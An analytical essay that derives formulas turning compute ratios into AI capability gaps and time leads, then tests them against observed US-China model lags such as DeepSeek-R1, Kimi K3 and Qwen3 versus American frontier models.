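# Translating compute ratios into capability gaps and time leads in AI

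## How a compute ratio becomes a number of months

Companies train artificial intelligence (AI) models on large numbers of specialised chips. The amount of calculation those chips perform, called "compute", strongly influences how capable a model becomes, and it varies widely between companies and countries. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a newsletter essay from Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI. Such figures come up in debates about chip export controls and about safety rules that might slow a leader down.

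Knowing that one company has ten times as much compute as another isn't enough to determine how much better its models are, or how many months the other company needs to match them. Analysts work out both by combining the ratio with estimates of how fast compute and methods improve. The arithmetic is short, and most of the difficulty lies in deciding which companies benefit from each other's discoveries.

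### Compute, methods and capability

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). According to the November 2026 figures in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute for frontier language models, the most capable of their day, has grown 5 times a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval: 4 to 6 times), which means it has doubled every 5.2 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also uses 5 times a year, and adds that the largest training runs have now probably passed 10^26 FLOP. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a somewhat slower rate of 4 times a year, but over the past decade.

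Better methods and data let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. This saving is usually called algorithmic progress and is given as a factor per year. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as the company's much older GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. From such comparisons, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* derives an efficiency improvement of a factor of 2 to 5 a year. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. A run of 10^25 FLOP with methods three times as efficient as last year's is equivalent to a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP with last year's methods.

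Estimates of the speed of algorithmic progress vary widely. The older reference point, Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, compared 231 models and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a reduction by a factor of about 2.8 a year, which most authors round to 3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated a yearly factor of about 6, though its results ranged from 1 to 50 depending on which family of models was used for calibration. In February 2026, Epoch AI's best guess was 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4 in 2025, a figure quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The highest estimate is 60, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggests in *Catch-Up Algorithmic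 Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

These figures do not all measure the same thing. The factor of 3 covers only pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out everything developers do to a model afterwards. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a similar figure from a study of the cost of running models, in which the price of a fixed capability fell by a factor of 3.22 a year after subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware. The factor of 60 describes catch-up. It tracks the cheapest model so far to reach a level that another model may have reached long before. The later model may have trained on a stronger model's outputs (distillation), and the usual accounting then omits the compute used to train the stronger model. This is a serious problem when calculating leads, because learning from the leader's model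 reduces only the follower's compute needs. Values of 3 and 6 are therefore safer for a base case.

Even those rest on thin data. Anson Ho, who led several of the studies, acknowledges in Epoch AI's essay that one of them assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any given time. He also acknowledges that, by one critic's estimate, the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

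Capability also needs a scale. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses the method of Ho and colleagues, who fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Epoch AI compares a difference of 8 points to about the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out. Another common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a set success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes skilled people.

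On the first of these scales compute shows logarithmic returns: each multiplication of compute by the same factor adds the same amount of capability. Ho and colleagues write this as

C = *k* ln F + *b*

where C is capability, F is training compute, *k* is the gain from more compute and *b* stands for the quality of the methods. They measured *k* on three generations of Meta's Llama models, comparing small and large models built to the same recipe, and got an average of 0.168 on their original scale. Tenfold compute then adds 0.39 units (own calculation: 0.168 × ln 10), slightly more than the distance between OpenAI's o1, at 2.28, and GPT-5, at 2.65. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* puts the same idea in human terms. Its rough estimate, drawn partly from how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did on exams with known human score distributions, is that tenfold effective compute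 moves a model up by about one standard deviation of human ability within a field.

### The basic conversion

Let the leader have *R* times the follower's training compute, and let both sides' compute grow by the same factor *g* each year. *R* is the compute ratio, here the ratio between one training run and another. After *T* years the follower's compute has grown by *g* multiplied by itself *T* times. It equals the leader's present compute when *g*^*T* = *R*, and taking logarithms gives

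*T* = ln *R* / ln *g*.

With *g* = 5, a threefold compute ratio gives a lead of 0.68 years, or about 8 months, and a tenfold ratio gives 1.43 years, or about 17 months (own calculation). Because the lead grows with the logarithm of the ratio, going from three to ten times the compute only roughly doubles the lead, and going from ten to a hundred times doubles it again.

*T* is the time lead, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present capability. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this forward-looking gap from the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader had the follower's present capability. Most published comparisons report the backward-looking gap because it doesn't require a forecast. The two gaps are equal if growth is steady and the compute ratio stays constant, but otherwise they differ.

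So far the formula contains compute alone. Suppose now that algorithmic progress is shared, meaning that the follower gets each improvement at the same time as the leader. Both sides multiply their compute by the same gain, so the leader's advantage in effective compute is still exactly *R*, a point Epoch AI makes about tenfold gaps in particular. What changes is the follower's speed. Its effective compute grows by *g* × *a* each year, with *a* standing for algorithmic progress, and the time lead shrinks to

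*T* = ln *R* / ln(*g* × *a*).

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) assumes shared progress of this kind, at 2.8 times a year, in its model of inequality between developers. The months below are my own calculations, using *g* = 5.

| Algorithmic progress | Lead at *R* = 3 | Lead at *R* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| left out of the formula | 8.2 months | 17.2 months |
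| shared, *a* = 2 | 5.7 months | 12.0 months |
| shared, *a* = 3 | 4.9 months | 10.2 months |
| shared, *a* = 6 | 3.9 months | 8.1 months |
| shared, *a* = 10 | 3.4 months | 7.1 months |
| shared, *a* = 50 | 2.4 months | 5.0 months |

The disagreement over *a* has a fairly small effect on the lead. Epoch AI's interval runs from 2 to 50, a factor of 25, but across that range the lead from a tenfold compute ratio falls only from 12 months to 5. *From AGI to ASI* multiplies 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for algorithms, and rounds the result down to tenfold growth in effective compute per year. At that rate, with shared progress, each factor of ten in the ratio is worth one year, which is a convenient rule for mental arithmetic.

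One can reach similar numbers without choosing a value for *a*. If tenfold compute adds 0.39 units of capability and the frontier rises by 0.55 units a year, as Ho and colleagues found, the gap takes about 8.4 months to close (own calculation). Their lowest and highest values of *k*, 0.12 and 0.20, give 6 and 10 months. This agrees well with the row for *a* = 6 but doesn't independently confirm it, since Ho and colleagues obtained the 6 from the same slope and largely the same data. The agreement does show that the shared version follows directly from their equation once leader and follower have the same *b*.

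### When the follower must find its own methods

The version without *a* is exact if each developer must find its own improvements and its pace of discovery depends only on its own compute, even though this version seems to leave out half of AI progress.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) contains a model of discovery that fits this description. In it, the speed of algorithmic progress depends only on the level a developer has already reached (ideas may get harder to find) and the compute it spends on experiments. If a follower has always had a tenth of the leader's compute, for both experiments and training, and compute grows fivefold a year, the follower always has the compute that the leader had 17 months earlier. It therefore makes the same discoveries in the same order, and trains equally good AI models, 17 months after the leader. Faster algorithmic progress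 speeds up both developers without changing the delay.

The capability gap depends on whether progress in methods is private or shared. If it is private and *a* = 3, the leader's methods improve 4.8-fold during those 17 months, so a tenfold ratio of training compute becomes a 48-fold ratio of effective compute (own calculation: 10 × 3^1.43). If it is shared, the ratio stays at ten. At 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the gap is about 20 points in the private case and about 12 in the shared case (own calculation, *R* = 10, *g* = 5, *a* = 3).

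This result can also occur without secrecy. Some methods save more when a developer has more compute, so a follower with less compute may gain less from them even after reading every paper. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. According to Epoch AI, the Transformer's advantage was 6.3 times at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If all algorithmic progress worked like this, a developer's efficiency would depend on the size of its training runs and hardly at all on the date. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if a developer has enough training compute to use them, and capability at fixed compute eventually stagnates at the square of that compute. A compute ratio of *R* then becomes a capability ratio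 of *R* squared, but yearly compute growth of *g* also becomes yearly capability growth of *g* squared. The squares cancel, so the lead is again ln *R* / ln *g* (own calculation).

It is uncertain how much of real progress is like this. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the large savings come from extrapolating their results by another five orders of magnitude. There is also contrary evidence, because capabilities improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which scale alone could not have produced. Epoch AI thinks better data is the more likely cause.

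### Between shared and private

Real developers lie somewhere between these cases, and a small extension of the formula covers the ground. Let each of the leader's improvements reach the follower after a delay of *d* years. The leader's advantage in effective compute is then *R* × *a*^*d*, and the time lead is

*T* = (ln *R* + *d* ln *a*) / ln(*g* × *a*).

This is the shared version when *d* = 0 and the private version when *d* = ln *R* / ln *g*. A follower whose discoveries depend on its own compute never waits longer than ln *R* / ln *g* for an improvement, because by then its own experiments would have produced it. In ordinary cases, therefore, the lead falls between the results of the two versions. For a tenfold ratio, that is 10 to 17 months with *a* = 3 and 8 to 17 months with *a* = 6.

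Epoch AI points out that even a company that understood a rival's new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a new training run. Setting *d* to three months raises the lead from 10.2 to 11.4 months (own calculation, *R* = 10, *g* = 5, *a* = 3). Working out what a rival did takes longer. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months. With a seven-month delay and the same inputs, the lead is 13 months. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they probably wouldn't do if they could copy everything they needed.

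It is harder to say whether *d* is growing. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) warns that proprietary data and secret methods could substantially slow the followers' progress. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds a shared gain of 7.5 times over the whole period in its sample of models, and differences between developers of up to 61 times.

### What the formulas take for granted

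Both versions assume that the compute ratio stays constant, and the private version also assumes that it was the same in the past. A follower that lost access to chips only last year has not yet fallen far behind in methods, however few chips it now has, so its lag starts out closer to the shared version's figure.

These conversions also assume that growth is steady and equal on both sides. Unequal growth changes *R* from year to year. Slower growth lengthens the lead even if *R* stays constant. At *g* = 3, a tenfold ratio with private progress gives a lead of 25 months instead of 17 (own calculation). There is reason to expect a slowdown. About a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 has come from longer training runs, by Epoch AI's estimate, and runs longer than about nine months are probably not worthwhile. Frontier developers would reach that limit around 2027.

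Less visibly, the conversion assumes that there is only one kind of compute. The compute used in training runs has grown 5 times a year, but the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5 times a year. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's total stock of compute was growing about 2.2 times a year, and expected training runs to outpace such stocks for only another year or two, by taking a larger share of them. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in spending at 4 times a year for Anthropic and 3 times for OpenAI. Anyone who takes *R* from a count of chips and *g* from training runs therefore assumes that both developers keep shifting chips towards training at the same rate. The formulas also leave out inference compute, which is used to run a model, although it makes reasoning models more capable.

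The choice of *g* may explain a well-known rule of thumb. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. The private version gives 17 months, which is within that range. But the essay also says that most advances by one country quickly reach the other, so the shared version applies, and it gives 8 to 10 months. The essay counts all of each country's computing power, however, and with *g* = 2.2 and *a* = 3 the shared version gives about 15 months (own calculation), also within the range.

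Converting a compute ratio into months requires only that capability keep rising with effective compute, in the same way for both developers. The stronger assumption that capability rises with the logarithm of compute is needed only for a fixed ratio to give a fixed number of points, wherever on the scale the two developers are. Other measures behave differently. For example, a constant ratio produces a smaller and smaller difference in loss, a model's average error in predicting text, as both developers scale up.

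If a follower copied the leader's models, the lead would be shorter than the low end of the bracket. Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it. If distillation cuts the compute the follower needs to a third and doesn't reduce the leader's, the effective ratio falls to 3.3, and the lead with shared progress falls from 10 months to about 5 (own calculation, *g* = 5, *a* = 3).

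A research feedback loop, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, would instead widen the lead. Both versions treat the leader's methods as improving at a steady rate, but a developer with more compute can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the American compute advantage over China, about nine to one, will increasingly turn into speed as AI improves. The leader's *a* would then rise faster than the follower's, and its advantage in effective compute would grow with no change in *R*.

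## The US-China compute gap of 2026: predicted and observed leads

The United States and China are a good test of these formulas because researchers have estimated both countries' compute and the lag between their models. In December 2026 Konstantin Pilz and Khan published *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* with the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. They estimate that the five largest American developers have on average about 10 times the compute of the five largest Chinese ones, with an 80% interval of 6 to 18. That ratio would put China's best models almost a year and a half behind if each side had to find its own improvements, but most measurements put them three to seven months behind.

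### What the tenfold figure counts

The ratio of 10 compares the total compute available to a developer, not the compute used in any one training run. Pilz and Khan also give two other ratios. One is an American advantage of 8.1 times, which counts all AI compute and assigns each chip to the home country of the company that uses it. Assigning chips to users matters because Chinese developers rent many of theirs abroad, and a count by location would credit those chips to countries such as Malaysia or Indonesia. Moonshot AI, the Chinese maker of the Kimi models, got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres outside China, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter that relays reporting by The Information.

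The other ratio compares memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips move data in and out of memory. It is 6.2 for the top five developers. Bandwidth often limits how fast a model can produce text, which matters for serving users and for training in which a model learns from its own attempts. Since 6.2 is well below the headline ratio of 10, the Chinese developers' chips must have about 1.6 times as much bandwidth per unit of arithmetic as the American developers' chips (own calculation: 10 / 6.2). Chinese developers are therefore less far behind in running models than the headline ratio implies.

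Epoch AI's data on chip imports offer a rough check. According to the summary by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI compute has landed in the United States since 2022 and about 10% in China, a ratio of 7.2 by location (own calculation). This is close to the ratio of 8.1 by user, even though the two counts treat rented chips differently.

Other ways of counting give very different ratios. An earlier estimate by IFP covered only the compute that each country would obtain in 2026. With no American chip exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would obtain 31 times as much as China. If the American government allowed sales of the B30A, an Nvidia chip meant for export to China, the ratio would fall below 4. Both figures describe one year's additions, which change the total only gradually. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger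 data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate the capacity of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. It has roughly 7% of the compute of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world, so the ratio between these single sites is about 14 (own calculation).

### Converting the ratio into months

With *g* = 5, as before, a tenfold ratio gives a lead of 17.2 months if progress is private. If it is shared, the lead is 10.2 months with *a* = 3 and 8.1 months with *a* = 6. The ends of Pilz and Khan's interval go through the same formulas. For a sixfold ratio and private progress, the steps are

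*T* = ln 6 / ln 5 = 1.792 / 1.609 = 1.11 years, or 13.4 months.

With shared progress and *a* = 3 they are

*T* = ln 6 / ln(5 × 3) = 1.792 / 2.708 = 0.66 years, or 7.9 months.

The table gives the leads for all of Pilz and Khan's figures (own calculations, *g* = 5).

| Compute ratio | Private progress | Shared, *a* = 3 | Shared, *a* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (low end of the interval) | 13.4 months | 7.9 months | 6.3 months |
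| 6.2 (memory bandwidth, top five) | 13.6 months | 8.1 months | 6.4 months |
| 8.1 (all compute, by users' home country) | 15.6 months | 9.3 months | 7.4 months |
| 10 (top five developers) | 17.2 months | 10.2 months | 8.1 months |
| 18 (high end of the interval) | 21.6 months | 12.8 months | 10.2 months |

Uncertainty about compute affects the predicted lead less than whether progress is shared or private. The high end of the compute interval is three times the low end, which changes the lead by five months if progress is shared and *a* = 3. Assuming private rather than shared progress changes it by seven months.

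The table counts all of a developer's compute but uses the growth rate of training runs. If total compute instead grows 2.5 times a year, like the capacity of newly sold chips, a tenfold ratio gives a lead of 30 months with private progress, or with shared progress, 14 months if *a* = 3 and 10 if *a* = 6 (own calculation). Using the growth rate of total compute is more consistent, but it makes every predicted lead longer, and the predictions in the table are already longer than most observed lags.

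### How far behind the models are

The longest series of measurements comes from Epoch AI and uses the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. This comparison best matches the compute estimate because it includes all Chinese models that Epoch AI has scored, whether or not their developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

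*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far models with freely downloadable weights trail proprietary ones. For each open-weight model, it counts the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first scored at least as high on the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, to when the open-weight model's own weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind by 3 December. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind at release, and DeepSeek-R1, the best-known model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, was 130 days behind.

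However, a country's open-weight lag can differ from its overall lag. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December, almost three times as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro was at its own release. Amazon has plenty of chips, but developers can keep their best models proprietary and may not put much of their compute into open-weight ones. The best Chinese open-weight model can also be behind the best Chinese model overall, in which case Raschka's figure would overstate China's lag.

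In cybersecurity the lag is longer. Barry used a version of Epoch AI's index that contains only cybersecurity tests in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The top open-weight model in October 2026 was GLM-5.3 from Zhipu AI (Z.ai). Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Some of these scores come from only a few tests. Developers may also limit this skill on purpose. Maier (2026) describes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* how Moonshot measured and reduced that model's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights. A cybersecurity lag based on the public version of such a model would overstate how far behind its developer is.

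Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, gave a higher figure in July 2026, saying that China's AI industry trails America's by six to 18 months, mainly because of limited computing power rather than a lack of talent (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*). This is an insider's judgement. The head of a laboratory knows things that benchmarks miss, but Liang's company wants more chips, so Liang may also be inclined to stress the effects of a shortage. Liang's own researchers were more optimistic in internal discussions in October, when they put the present gap at three to six months, Parekh reports.

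Most other published figures are at the short end of the range. A Mozilla report in September 2026 put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. A 2026 study from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence concluded that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. But the study looks at research output and citations as well as model performance, and a country can lead in published papers while its best model is months behind.

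### Release dates and unreleased models

All the benchmark lags above are backward-looking, so they depend on two release dates. Between releases, the lag grows by one day per day. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag rose from 64 days on 4 November to 93 days on 3 December because no better open-weight model appeared. The formulas assume smooth growth, so the fairest comparison is between their predicted leads and the average lag over a whole release cycle. For a follower that releases a better model every four months, the average lag is two months longer than the lag on release day (own calculation). Raschka's release-day figures therefore look somewhat too favourable to the followers when compared with a predicted lead.

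The lag also depends on which release date is used. Moonshot offered the model through its paid service on 23 October, before it released the weights (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Using that date, the lag was 52 days instead of 64 (own calculation).

A gap in points, by contrast, jumps whenever the leader releases a new model. When Kimi K3.1 Pro launched, it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's other measure, the Intelligence Index, and only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. Six weeks later it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). In between, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, which raised the record on Epoch AI's index from 169 to 174. Changes to the Intelligence Index's tests between versions may also explain part of the wider gap. Measurements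 of the same model's gap in October and December could therefore differ by a factor of four.

One can use the Progress Index to check whether the forward-looking lead is much longer than the backward-looking one. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. The proprietary frontier was already at 323 or higher on 9 June, so it rose by at most 45 points in the five months to Fable 5.2's release on 9 November. At that pace, Chinese models would need about three and a half months or more to gain the 31 points that separate Kimi K3.1 Pro from Fable 5.2 (own calculation). The two leads are therefore about equal here, provided that Chinese models keep improving as fast as the American frontier did.

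Unreleased models are harder to deal with. If the leader finishes its models some time before releasing them, and the follower does the same, then

true lag = measured lag + leader's delay − follower's delay.

Only the difference between the two delays matters. OpenAI's o3 gives an idea of its possible size. Epoch AI's table dates the announcement to 20 December 2024 and the release to 16 April 2025, nearly four months later. The next July the Chinese company Alibaba released a version of its Qwen3 model that scored 145.3 on the index, against 146.8 for o3. It came 100 days after o3's release but about seven months after the announcement (own calculation). If the version OpenAI announced was already as good as the one it released, and if Alibaba released its model promptly, the true lag was twice the measured one. (The 100 days are slightly less than the four-month minimum that Epoch AI gives,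 but Qwen3's score is uncertain by about three points either way, enough to change which American model counts as its equal.)

A delay like this could explain why the observed lead is 7 months rather than the 10 predicted if progress is shared, because American developers would only have to hold models back 3 months longer than Chinese developers do. To explain the shortfall from the 17 months predicted if progress is private, they would have to have held models back 10 months longer on average since 2023, and nothing in the release record suggests delays that long.

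Benchmarks can understate how far a follower lags. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against measuring all past models with a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits models of a particular era. On an old test, the best models all score close to the maximum, so their scores no longer show the differences between them. There is also some evidence that open-weight models do worse on practical work than on standard tests. When Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own daily work, the open-weight ones struggled even with well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, where the closed frontier models did best. Mantell and Stewart don't express this difference in months, but it suggests the real lag is somewhat longer than the indices show.

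### Two models released two weeks apart

Epoch AI's table also lists the training compute of some models, which allows a test with *R* as the ratio between two training runs. Alibaba released its Qwen3 reasoning model on 25 July 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. Epoch AI estimates that Qwen3 used 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP and GPT-5 used 6.6 × 10^25, a ratio of about 14. Because the releases were only 13 days apart, the difference in score measures the capability gap fairly directly.

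If progress is shared and *a* = 3, the predicted lead is 11.6 months, or 13.5 points at the frontier's pace of 14 index points a year. If progress is private, the predicted lead is 19.5 months, or almost 23 points. The observed scores were 150.0 and 145.3, a gap of 4.7 points, or about four months of frontier progress (own calculations, *g* = 5). Even at the bottom of Qwen3's interval, 141.9, the gap would be only about 8 points.

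Epoch AI labels its compute figure for GPT-5 as speculative, and an error in that figure would change the prediction. However, the error would have to be large for the shared version to produce a gap of 4.7 points. GPT-5 would need to have used only about two and a half times as much compute as Qwen3 (own calculation).

The ratio changes greatly if other models are compared. GPT-5 used only 4.4 times as much compute as Alibaba's larger Qwen3-Max, while Grok 4, from the American company xAI, used 33 times as much as Qwen3-Max (own calculations from Epoch AI's estimates, all three speculative). Yet Grok 4 scored 2.6 points lower than GPT-5, which came out a month later and used about an eighth of the compute. Differences in method can therefore easily outweigh a large difference in compute between individual models, even within one country.

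### ByteDance's Seed and DeepSeek

Comparing two Chinese companies removes some of the complications. Seed, ByteDance's AI research division, probably has about ten times as much compute as DeepSeek. Both are subject to export controls and can study the same American models. By the calculations above, Seed should lead DeepSeek by 17 months if progress is private and by 8 to 10 months if it is shared.

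The American frontier limits how large Seed's lead can be. DeepSeek's V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, scored 144.6 on Epoch AI's index. A 17-month lead would mean that Seed had a model of that quality in June 2024. The best-known American release of that month, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 130.0, so Seed would have been about a year ahead of it. With shared progress and *a* = 3, Seed would have reached 144.6 in January 2025, almost three months before OpenAI released o3. Both dates conflict with Epoch AI's finding that every frontier model since 2023 was American. With *a* = 6, Seed would have reached that score in late March 2025, about three weeks before o3, which is within the error of the scores (own calculations).

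Even that last case would hold only if Seed were level with the American frontier. DeepSeek-V3.2 came seven and a half months after o3, which is about the average lag for Chinese models. If Seed was three to four months behind the Americans, about as close as any Chinese developer has come, it led DeepSeek by no more than about four months (own calculation). The lead may have been smaller, or there may have been none.

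So a tenfold advantage inside China seems to produce at most half the lead that shared progress implies, and at most a quarter of the lead that private progress implies. Several things could explain this. Pilz and Khan's figures describe 2026, and if the tenfold estimate for Seed is equally recent, the ratio may have been smaller while the two companies were training their 2025 models. ByteDance also runs a popular chatbot and makes image and video models, so a smaller share of its compute may go into the language models that the index measures. If both companies learn much of what they know from American models, both will tend to be a few months behind the American frontier, almost regardless of their own compute.

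Another pair of Chinese models fits this pattern, though more weakly. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max used about 3.6 times as much training compute as Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. With shared progress and *a* = 3, this implies a lead of nearly six months for Alibaba, but Moonshot reached almost the same score only six weeks later (own calculation). The comparison favours Moonshot, because Kimi K2 Thinking reasons at length before answering and the tested version of Qwen3-Max does not.

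### Which version fits better

Running the formulas in reverse gives the compute ratio that would produce each observed lag. The table uses *g* = 5 and, for shared progress, *a* = 3 (own calculations).

| Observed lag | Months | Implied ratio, shared progress | Implied ratio, private progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, all Chinese models, average since 2023 | 7 | 4.9 | 2.6 |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 | 3 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
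| Barry, open-weight models in cybersecurity | 6 to 7 | 3.9 to 4.9 | 2.2 to 2.6 |
| DeepSeek researchers, October 2026 | 3 to 6 | 2.0 to 3.9 | 1.5 to 2.2 |
| Liang Wenfeng, July 2026 | 6 to 18 | 3.9 to 58 | 2.2 to 11 |

Shared progress fits clearly better than private progress. Under shared progress, the average lag of seven months corresponds to a compute ratio of about five, which is half of Pilz and Khan's central estimate and a little below their interval. With *a* = 6, the ratio is 7.3, which is inside the interval. The same lag would require a ratio of 2.6 if progress were private, far below any of their figures. Only the upper part of Liang's range is long enough for private progress, and the range is so wide that it also fits shared progress.

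The shared version still predicts leads that are too long. Its prediction is within a few months of Epoch AI's average, but Kimi K3.1 Pro trails by much less than it predicts. With a tenfold compute ratio, a three-month lag would require effective compute to grow about 10,000-fold a year (own calculation), which no plausible rate of algorithmic progress could achieve. At least for the best Chinese models, the effective compute ratio must be much smaller than the chip ratio.

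One possible reason is that developers put different shares of their compute into a single model. If Chinese developers devote twice as large a share to their best model as American developers do, a tenfold ratio in chips becomes a fivefold ratio between training runs. The shared version then gives a lead of 7.1 months (own calculation, *g* = 5, *a* = 3), which matches Epoch AI's average almost exactly. This explanation is plausible, because a company with more customers needs more of its chips to serve them. But GPT-5 and the Qwen3 model are a counterexample, because the ratio between their training runs was about 14, no smaller than the ratio in chips, and the gap was still only about four months. A developer also cannot always concentrate its chips at will, since one of China's largest data centres has only a fourteenth of the compute of the largest American one.

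Some of the remaining difference between the predicted and observed leads arises because Pilz and Khan average over five developers on each side, whereas the lags are based on whichever Chinese model is best. When several companies release models, the best one will owe part of its performance to luck.

The models of December 2026 were trained on compute available earlier, so that month's compute ratio does not explain their capabilities. According to Parekh, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 in the summer with the help of Nvidia chips abroad, before the rule requiring licences for such data centres in five countries took effect on 19 November. Existing sites have 90 days to obtain a licence. If the rule cuts off much of this compute, the effect on Chinese models will appear in 2027.

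The remaining factor is distillation from American models. DeepSeek's researchers expected the gap to widen from between three and six months to nine months if American companies stopped distillation completely. Nine months is the midpoint of the 8 to 10 months predicted for a tenfold compute ratio, assuming shared progress.

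## DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3: followers closer than their compute suggests

Two Chinese models, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026, seemed to come much closer to the American frontier than would be expected from a tenfold compute ratio. Both releases started arguments about whether compute still decides who leads. American officials have since accused both companies of training on the outputs of American models. If the accusations are true, the compute ratio alone overstates the leader's advantage.

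### DeepSeek-R1, January 2025

DeepSeek published R1's weights on 20 January 2025. On mathematics and science tests, the model roughly matched OpenAI's o1, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026). DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens (word fragments), against $60 for o1-preview, the first public version of o1. The company put the computing cost of V3, the base model under R1, at $5.576 million, not counting earlier research. A later paper put the cost of the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1 at about $294,000. Outside estimates for American models of the period ran from $79 million for GPT-4 to $192 million for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Nvidia's shares fell 17% between 24 and 27 January, as investors worried that developers might need far fewer chips than planned.

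Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Its estimate for o1, 4 × 10^25 FLOP, is speculative and assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute in the later stages of training. On these estimates, o1 took 10 times as much compute as R1. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, about four months before R1 came out. With shared progress, a four-month lag corresponds to a compute ratio of only about 2.5 (own calculation, *g* = 5, *a* = 3).

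### Kimi K3, July 2026

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that it scored 57.1 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, against 59.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 58.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Unlike R1, K3 was not especially cheap. By Taboga's figures, running the index cost $2,437 with K3 and $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Nvidia's shares fell by only 4.6% this time, while those of K3's Chinese rivals Zhipu AI and MiniMax fell by 35% and 17%. Other news was moving markets in both periods, but the pattern suggests that investors saw K3 as a new competitor rather than as evidence that AI needs less compute.

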